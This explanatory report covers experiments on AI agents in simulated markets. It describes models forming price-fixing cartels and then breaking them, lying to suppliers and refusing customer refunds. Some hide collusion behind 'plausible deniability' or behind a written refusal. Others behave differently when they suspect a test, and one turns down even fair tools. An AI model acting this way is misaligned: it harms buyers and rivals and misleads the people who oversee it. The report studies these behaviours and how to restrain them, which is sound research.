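The main evidence comes from a simulated vending machine business. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by Andon Labs, which studies how AI agents run businesses, an agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Unhappy customers can write at any time to demand refunds. The agent's standing instructions state that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

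Vending-Bench Arena is a competitive version in which several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one on its own balance. The instructions therefore set both λ and θ to zero. The agents don't learn from their scores, so any other inclinations come from earlier training.

According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), customers in the arena almost always pick the cheapest option. The market is therefore close to price competition between sellers of identical products.

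### Seven months of arena games

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed against its predecessor Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The business magazine Inc. quotes an email in which Opus 4.6 told one rival that it was already coordinating with another. According to the fan site Claude World, Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals to charge the same prices, including $3.00 for water.

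Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs tested in May, fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models. But in one run it agreed to a rival's proposal, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It also joined agreements to divide the market.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five arena games played in June between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations that Andon Labs uses internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities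 to collude, but the share of its emails about coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

In July, Claude Opus 5 faced OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in a simulated vending competition. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Andon Labs lists $11,182 as Opus 5's average balance when the model ran a machine alone, so the figure doesn't measure what the cartels earned. Vending Times and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) both present it as the result of this competition.

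Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no collusion in four arena games that the next three models played against each other in September. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Its opponents were different too, and a cartel needs at least two willing members, but the rejections suggest that Opus 5.5 itself was less willing to collude than Opus 5.

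### Proposing a cartel and then undercutting it

These games show that an agent can start a cartel without being told to care about its rivals. Training might still have left the models with some concern for rivals that the instructions didn't remove, as the generous choices of Lu and colleagues' unmodified GPT-4o suggest. But such concern doesn't explain the behavior of Opus 5 well, because the model joined cartels in every game and broke more agreements than its two opponents combined.

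Proposing a cartel can be a way to beat the other sellers. If they keep to a minimum price, the agent that proposed it can charge slightly less and take most of their customers. GPT-5.6 Sol's conduct fits this strategy, although the agent may have proposed the minimum sincerely and then changed its mind. Buyers face high prices at every machine if the cartel holds, but if one seller soon undercuts it, at least one machine charges less than the agreed minimum.

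The counts of broken agreements are hard to interpret without knowing how many agreements the agents made and how long each one lasted. Opus 5 may have broken more agreements only because it made more.

It also isn't clear that starting cartels increased profits. Fable 5 started every cartel in the June games but finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 may have gained from staying out, since a seller outside a cartel can undercut its members. But an agent's final balance also depends on how well it negotiates with suppliers and keeps its machine stocked. In the May games, for example, Opus 4.8 lost a good deal of money to fraudulent wholesalers.

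In theory, concern for rivals should help sustain agreements like these in a market like this one, because it makes undercutting less tempting without raising the price that punishment leads to. Nobody seems to have tested this in the arena. A simple test would be to tell each agent to add half of its rivals' balances to its own score, then compare the number of broken agreements and the prices with those in ordinary games. The agents know that the year will end, so researchers would need to look separately at the last weeks, when little time remains to punish a cheater.

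### What the agents wrote about the law, their rivals and their customers

The agents write out their reasoning before they act, and several wrote that price-fixing was wrong or illegal. Early in one run, Fable 5 called it "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and ruled it out. Later in that run, it considered proposing a price agreement to a rival because price cuts were hurting them both. It wrote that the agreement could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". In two other passages, it described a plan as "technically collusion" and went ahead. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 noted the Sherman Act, the American law against price-fixing, and then coordinated prices anyway.

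The prospect of a penalty seems to have mattered more. Agents in the simulation have a tool for reporting each other's unfair behavior, and Opus 4.8 considered whether collusion was "something I'd get reported for". It decided that the rules didn't forbid "tacit price coordination" and accepted the agreement, although coordination by email is explicit, not tacit. In another case, it turned down a plan to raise prices together as "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs contrasts this with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rejected collusion with the words "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains".

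Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits may also depend on the risk of getting caught. Fable 5 lied to suppliers and fixed prices, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the researchers tried to make it. Andon Labs points out that price coordination and mild deception are harder to detect than outright fraud. Another possibility is that the model's training included more examples of fraud than of price-fixing.

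The agents' comments about their rivals were mostly strategic. Fable 5 planned to make one competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could influence his prices. When a seller at another machine broke an agreement, Opus 4.8 warned that this seller "would bleed out first" in a price war. It added, "I genuinely don't want that for any of us." Because this expression of concern was part of a threat to make the seller raise its prices, it is weak evidence that Opus 4.8 cared what happened to that seller.

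Emails can also make an agent look more law-abiding than it is. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes how Fable 5 refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match the cartel's prices. Someone who read only the emails would have counted this as a refusal, even though customers would have paid the cartel's price.

Customers appear mainly as a cost. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying one customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.6 listed avoiding refunds among its successes for the year. Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 across six arena games, according to TechRepublic. When Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Sonnet 4.5 explained why they would or wouldn't collude, they wrote about profit, risk, rules and their own integrity, but didn't mention that buyers would pay more.

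An agent can also refuse to collude without caring much about customers. Opus 5.5 rejected every cartel, but it refused refunds and lied to suppliers. In one email, it reduced the prices it had really paid by about a fifth and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. Its rejection of cartels looks more like obedience to a specific rule than the result of a positive consumer weight θ.

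### Whether it matters that the customers weren't real

The agents often knew they were in a simulation. If no real person pays the higher price, an agent that cares a lot about consumers has no reason to avoid a cartel. Cotten and colleagues' student sellers also colluded more when a robot replaced the consumer. An agent might reasonably treat price-fixing in the arena as a legal move in a game, like bluffing in poker.

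One reply is that the agents could not be certain their customers were simulated. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that when a model suspects a test, it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". An agent selling to real people would also see orders, emails and a bank balance, much as an agent in the arena does. If it colludes whenever it believes its customers are simulated, it will also collude against real customers whenever it mistakes them for simulated ones.

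This reply justifies concern about the agents' conduct, but the arena still doesn't measure how much they care about real buyers. The problem may be getting worse. According to the Chinese news report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026), when Claude Fable 5.2 ran a vending machine alone, it recognized the test, remembered details from the paper that describes it, and mistook customers' complaints for exam questions.

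Models can also behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that invited them to cheat. Adding a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent.

Opus 5.5 might therefore have avoided cartels in September because it suspected that Andon Labs was looking for them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test shaped Opus 5.5's choices in 36 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's own audits. The figure was 32 percent for Opus 5, which colluded in every arena game. The difference is small, and an agent trying to impress an examiner probably wouldn't lie and refuse refunds, as Opus 5.5 did. A real change in its attitude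 toward cartels seems more likely, though there were only four games.

### Agents that knew an advantage was unfair

In the arena, an agent has to come up with the idea of a cartel and work out whom it would hurt. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) removed both steps by offering twelve language models a secret advantage and telling them that it was unfair to the other participants. The models could decline without an explicit penalty.

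The offers concerned two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card. The next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses a challenge faces a rising risk of elimination. The other game was a text version of Cleanup, in which players collect apples and must keep a river clean.

The advantage was either a private channel for messaging one partner or secret hints for both partners, such as advice never to challenge each other. An agent that accepted the offer chose a partner, and the advantage worked only if the partner also agreed. Zeng and Rudzicz made each offer 500 times to the smaller models and 100 times to the larger ones.

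They then changed the wording of the offer but not the tool. The neutral wording still described access as private and exclusive, but didn't mention unfairness or working against others. Another version left out only the description of the advantage as unfair. The table gives the percentage of offers each model accepted, first for the channel and then for the hints.

| Model | Described as unfair | Neutral wording | Game designer not mentioned | "Unfair" left out | Ethical concerns raised | Ethical concerns and penalties |
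|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 81 / 83 | 42 / 52 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 95 / 100 | 51 / 65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 62 / 55 | 33 / 35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 19 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 52 |
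| LLaMA-3-70B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 / 0 | 58 / 90 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 86 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 52 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 / 98 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 16 | 0 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
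| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 49 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Ten of the twelve models accepted almost every offer they recognized as unfair. When smaller models then played with the tools, they did considerable harm to the other players. In Liar's Bar, partners with the private channel cut their rate of challenges from 98 to 31 percent, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. In Cleanup, the scores of players outside the alliance almost stopped growing.

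The models may have assumed that an offer from the game's designer was part of the rules. When the offer no longer mentioned the designer, Qwen2.5-7B stopped accepting the channel and GPT-4.1 accepted it about half as often. Most of the other models accepted it just as readily as before, so that assumption explains only part of the result.

Among the eight models above the smallest size, a mention of ethical concerns, without any threat of a penalty, was enough to reduce acceptance to between 0 and 16 percent. These models had already recognized that the tool was unfair, so the warning added no new fact about the harm. It may have signaled that the ethics of the choice mattered in this game, or simply that refusal was the expected answer.

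Refusals don't necessarily show concern for the other players either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the unfair tools, but it also refused useful tools that were open to everyone on equal terms. Qwen2.5-72B refused the unfair tools and always accepted the fair ones, as a model that cared about fairness would. But when the secret tools were described in neutral terms, both models accepted them, and did so more often than they accepted harmless tools described in the same way. The secret tools still gave two players an advantage over the other two, so a model that weighed the consequences for others would have had much the same reason to refuse them.

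Claude still refused when the offer left out the word "unfair". It accepted only when the offer also stopped presenting the tool as a way to work against the other players. This is consistent with some concern for outsiders, but only when someone else has pointed out that they will lose. Zeng and Rudzicz found the same dependence on wording in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Price-fixing proposals are unlikely to include such a warning, and a neutral description like Fable 5's "market stabilization" would leave it out.

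The models' explanations resemble those from the vending machine tests. GPT-4.1 often acknowledged that the advantage was unfair but accepted it for strategic reasons, while Claude cited fairness when it refused. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximize survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100 to 14 percent, and DeepSeek-R1's fell to 24 percent. GPT-4.1 still accepted the channel every time, and the eight models with publicly available weights that weren't run through a company's own service didn't change. An instruction to care only about the bank balance may therefore make some models less reluctant to collude, but removing it would not make most of these models refuse.

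The outsiders in these games are competing language models, not buyers. The experiment therefore measures how willing a model is to join one rival against the others, which is closer to a cartel that drives out a third seller than to one that overcharges the public. A model might treat customers better than it treats opponents in a bluffing game, where everyone expects to be deceived.

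## Adding consumers to an AI seller's objective, or forbidding collusion instead

The vending machine agents had no instruction to consider how much their buyers paid. A designer could make a pricing agent take buyers' interests into account by adding consumer surplus to its reward. The designer could instead leave the reward alone and forbid the agent to collude, or penalize it for high prices.

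### What a consumer term requires

Sales records don't show how much buyers would have been willing to pay, but to set a price, an agent only needs to know how much consumer surplus changes when the price changes. If the margin in the linear market falls from 60 to 40, buyers save 20 on each of the 60 units they were already buying, so they gain at least 1,200. They now buy 80 units and gain at most 20 on each, so their total gain is at most 1,600. The true gain is 1,400, halfway between these bounds because demand is a straight line.

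The designer still has to estimate how sales respond to price, and past sales can be misleading. A toy shop that raises its prices every December and sells more each time might conclude that its customers don't mind paying more. Changing prices at random would avoid this error, but a competitor could mistake a random cut for the start of a price war.

It is also hard to count the people who buy nothing, because a seller's own records may contain no trace of them. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, they are 6 percent of potential customers at the one-period equilibrium price and 27 percent at the monopoly price. As the price rises from the first level to the second, consumer surplus falls from 71.5 to 32.7 per 100 potential customers, while the sellers' joint profit rises from 44.6 to 67.5.

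The weight on consumer surplus has to be set with the number of sellers in mind, because n sellers charge less than cost once θ exceeds 1/n. For this reason, *Corporate social responsibility, profits and welfare with managerial firms* (Fanti and Buccella, 2017) restricts most of its analysis of two firms to weights of at most 0.5. Suppose two sellers in the linear market use an agent with θ = 0.25. If three more sellers enter with the same agent, the margin falls from 24 to −6.3, and all five lose money on every unit. An agent that also puts weight λ on its rivals' profits needs θ = λ(n − 1)/n to bring the price back down to the level selfish agents would reach.

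The agent must also be unable to inflate the surplus estimate. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares a reward function to an incomplete contract, which never covers everything its writer wanted. If the agent produces the estimate itself, it can earn more reward by reporting a larger surplus than by cutting its price. Two agents with θ = 0.25 that can report any figure have no reason to charge less than selfish sellers, so the margin returns from 24 to 40 even though the reported surplus is high.

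Someone other than the agent therefore has to calculate the surplus, using records the agent can't edit. The starting price also has to come from outside the agent. Otherwise, an agent that earns credit for price cuts could start with an absurdly high price and earn credit for each cut.

### Who would deploy such an agent

An owner who wants only profit can still gain by giving an agent a different objective, because rivals respond to what the agent will do. Economists call this strategic delegation. When firm 1 in the linear market puts weight θ on consumer surplus and firm 2 is selfish, firm 2 produces less. Firm 1's owner therefore maximizes profit by setting θ = 1/3, which raises it from 1,600 to 1,800 and lowers the margin from 40 to 30.

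Firm 2's owner has the same incentive. Fanti and Buccella note that if both owners choose a weight in this way, each settles on about 0.22. The margin is then 26.3. Each firm earns 1,232, less than if both had stayed selfish, and buyers gain from the owners' rivalry.

Hadfield and Koh describe a general version of this situation, a "preference selection game" in which people first choose the reward functions of their AI agents, and the agents then bargain over a surplus. People can rarely choose what a human agent wants, but they can in principle give an AI agent almost any preferences. If two owners have 100 to divide, for example, each might want an agent that refuses to accept less than 60, but if both use such an agent, there is no deal. Hadfield and Koh warn that this kind of "race to the bottom" could destroy the surplus.

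Most AI sellers set prices rather than quantities, which reverses the owner's incentive. If one firm cuts its price, a rival with a similar product usually does the same, so an owner loses by making the agent favor buyers. In De Haas and Paha's example of differentiated products, giving the agent some concern for the rival (λ = 0.25) raises both firms' prices, which increases the owner's profit by 0.4 percent and the rival's by 3.4 percent.

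Even where firms choose quantities, an owner can keep a consumer term but undo its effect. In Fanti and Buccella's main model, outside groups set θ, but each owner can also pay the manager a bonus or charge a penalty for each unit sold, choosing the amount that maximizes profit. Their formulas give the following results for the linear market.

| Consumer weight (θ) | Bonus per unit | Total output | Margin | Joint profit | Consumer surplus |
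|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 96 | 24 | 2,304 | 4,608 |
| 0.25 | −3.3 | 93.3 | 26.7 | 2,489 | 4,356 |
| 0.5 | −30 | 90 | 30 | 2,700 | 4,050 |
| 1 | −80 | 80 | 40 | 3,200 | 3,200 |

As θ rises, firms earn more and buyers are worse off. When θ = 0, an owner pays its manager a bonus for extra sales because the rival cuts half a unit for every unit the owner's firm adds. When θ = 0.5, the rival's manager cuts only a third of a unit, so the owner gains less from encouraging sales. Owners respond by replacing the bonus with a penalty on sales, which more than cancels the managers' concern for buyers.

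The harm is relative to the first row, where sales bonuses had already lowered the margin to 24. Buyers are still better off for any θ below 1 than they would be with selfish firms that use no bonuses and charge 40. Fanti and Buccella's result is therefore a weaker case against consumer-minded objectives than it first seems. It is still a good reason to check the whole reward, because an auditor who checked only that a pricing agent's reward included consumer surplus would miss a penalty on volume elsewhere in the formula.

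Objectives that go beyond profit can also benefit everyone. *Strategic Leadership in Corporate Social Responsibility* (Albuquerque and Cabral, 2022) studies profit-seeking owners who commit their firms to a mission statement. In its main case, two firms choose between an old technology and a clean one that is cheaper if both adopt it but ruinous for a firm that adopts it alone. With the paper's example costs, each firm earns 0.056 if both keep the old technology and 0.083 if both switch. But a firm that keeps the old technology while the other switches earns 0.125, so neither profit maximizer will switch.

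If both firms' mission statements put a value of 0.05 on the clean technology, switching is worth 0.133 to a firm whose rival also switches. Both can then switch and earn higher profits, and buyers pay less because costs have fallen. The statements in this model cover technology, wages and supply chains but not consumer surplus, so the result doesn't show that owners would voluntarily add a consumer term to a pricing agent's objective.

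Any such commitment works only if rivals believe it. Albuquerque and Cabral point out that an owner could secretly renegotiate a manager's contract, and consider a public mission statement more credible. An owner can privately rewrite an AI agent's prompt within seconds. But Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents might be able to read each other's source code, which would make a commitment much easier to check.

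### Warnings, penalties and a third seller

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, kept the agents' goal of long-run profit and tested three ways of restraining them. The experiment recreated Fish and colleagues' market with the language model DeepSeek-V3.1, using both the profit prompt and the undercutting prompt. Each combination had seven runs of 300 periods. The table gives average prices over the last 50 periods.

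| Restraint | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt | One-period equilibrium | Profit-prompt runs above equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 | 1.473 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 1.453 | 1.473 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty | 1.508 | 1.432 | 1.473 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller | 1.325 | 1.290 | 1.389 | 0 of 7 |

The warning told agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices "may trigger intervention or penalties". It lowered prices under the profit prompt, but in most runs prices stayed above the equilibrium.

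The penalty lowered the profit shown to agents, who got no explanation for it. It equaled a running total of each seller's overcharges above the equilibrium price, multiplied by a probability of detection. The running total faded by a tenth each period, and the probability rose when the average price had been high for 25 periods or had just gone up. Two sellers who held the monopoly price would each lose about 16 of their 34 in profit, leaving each with about 18, less than the 22 they would earn at the equilibrium price.

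The formula still left room for collusion. Two sellers who knew the formula would do best by holding their prices at about 1.65, where each would keep nearly 27. The agents charged well below that, and Garra found no clear sign in their written plans that they had noticed a regulator. They seem to have learned only that high prices brought poor profits.

The third seller was a program that drew a random price between about 1.43 and 1.52. Adding it lowered the equilibrium to 1.389, but prices fell further than that. Garra points out that a regulator can't add a real competitor as easily as it can add a warning.

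These results are exploratory, with one model and seven runs per cell. Garra's statistical tests compare the two prompts with each other, not each restraint with the unrestrained market. The gap between prompts was no longer significant with a warning or a penalty, but a real gap could easily go undetected in seven runs. Under the undercutting prompt, agents had been charging less than the equilibrium price, and they charged more with either the warning or the penalty.

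*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, tested a less precise penalty in the same market and found little effect. A language model acting as a "Warden" chose the fines and was told to keep prices low but fine as little as possible. The average price fell only from 1.669 to 1.641 with two sellers, and rose from 1.551 to 1.629 with three. With two sellers, the fines took about 4 percent of profits, close to the 5 percent that Garra's penalty took by the end under the profit prompt. So how a fine changes with price may matter more than its size, although the two experiments used different models. The position paper also cites an experiment by Syrnikov and colleagues in which restraints worked better on agents that chose quantities.

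### Why the same instruction can raise or lower prices

A simpler restraint is to tell the agent not to collude. Keppo and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, without telling the agents how to avoid collusion. In five runs, the average price set by two patient agents fell from 2.312, above the monopoly price, to 1.044, barely above the cost of 1.

In the position paper's experiments, the same kind of instruction backfired on a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The researchers still told the model to maximize long-run profit, but added that it was "imperative" to avoid both intentional and tacit collusion. The average price across 20 runs rose from 1.669 to 1.900. When they also described how cartels work, the average reached 2.068.

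This doesn't look like successful collusion. Two sellers who steadily charged 1.90 would each earn about 33.7 per period, but these agents earned 24.4, less than the 27.4 they had earned without the instruction. Their prices must have varied widely around the average. The researchers think the extra text made the small model reason less well. They then gave the same instruction to GPT-5.4, and its average price fell from 1.554 to 1.474, almost exactly the one-period equilibrium. The market and the wording were the same, so the change of model explains why the price rose in one case and fell in the other.

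The difference in models may not fully explain why GPT-5.4 stopped at the equilibrium price while GPT-5-mini priced almost at cost. The position paper's agents began with a record of one round in which both prices were within 0.05 of the equilibrium, so an agent that avoided collusion by leaving its price unchanged would have stayed near 1.47. Keppo and colleagues' agents had no such starting point.

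GPT-5-mini also tended toward extremes. Two agents told to care only about the current period charged 1.046, even though their instructions didn't mention collusion. The anti-collusion instruction may have moved the patient agents from one extreme to the other. At 1.044, each seller earns about a tenth of what it would earn at the equilibrium, and few firms would keep using an agent that priced this way. Competition law doesn't require prices this low either, since a self-interested seller with no agreement would charge more.

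### Weighing an objective against a rule

An agent can follow an instruction not to collude without estimating anyone's welfare, but it has to decide what counts as collusion. GPT-5-mini seems to have treated almost any profit as collusion. A ban on agreements can also fail to prevent high prices that sellers set without agreeing, such as the monopoly price that two sellers with a team reward would charge in a single period.

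A penalty based on price would catch that case. But Garra could calculate the competitive price only because the experiment's demand formula and costs were known. A real authority would have to estimate both, which takes much the same data as estimating consumer surplus. Making the rule more precise therefore reduces its advantage in simplicity over a consumer term.

A consumer term in the seller's objective can cover harms that nobody thought to forbid. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected every cartel in the vending machine tests but still refused refunds. An agent that counted its customers' losses would have a reason to give refunds, if the surplus estimate included them.

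Adding consumers to sellers' objectives doesn't rule out cartels, since sellers that care about consumers can still gain by agreeing on a higher price. The two proposals therefore work best together. In the linear market, a rule that prevents agreements lowers the margin of two selfish sellers from 60 to 40, and also giving consumers a weight of θ = 0.25 lowers it to 24.

The obstacle to using both is that the deployer has to agree. Keppo and colleagues note that firms may have little incentive to add an anti-collusion prompt and that outsiders would struggle to verify one. Both problems also apply to a consumer term. Firms have a legal reason to avoid explicit price-fixing but no comparable duty to value their customers' surplus, so the most likely adopters of a consumer term are public bodies, nonprofits and customer-owned firms. Even the legal reason is limited, because tacit collusion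 is largely legal and pricing agents can keep prices high without communicating.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that reasoning agents pass a behavioral test before they make market decisions. Examiners would judge an agent by the prices it charges when competing with a variety of rivals and would ignore its stated reasons. One experiment in the paper supports ignoring them. Adjusting the small model's internal activity while it reasoned moved its average price anywhere from 1.494 to 1.766, but another model that read the reasoning rated it about equally likely to be collusive throughout, at 32 to 34 percent.

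Under the proposal, a certificate would apply to one fixed prompt template, and changing the prompt or the model later would void it. An agent might still recognize the test and behave well only during it. But examiners who measured prices could assess an agent with a consumer term as easily as one with a rule against collusion, and they would notice if a hidden penalty on volume had canceled the term's effect.
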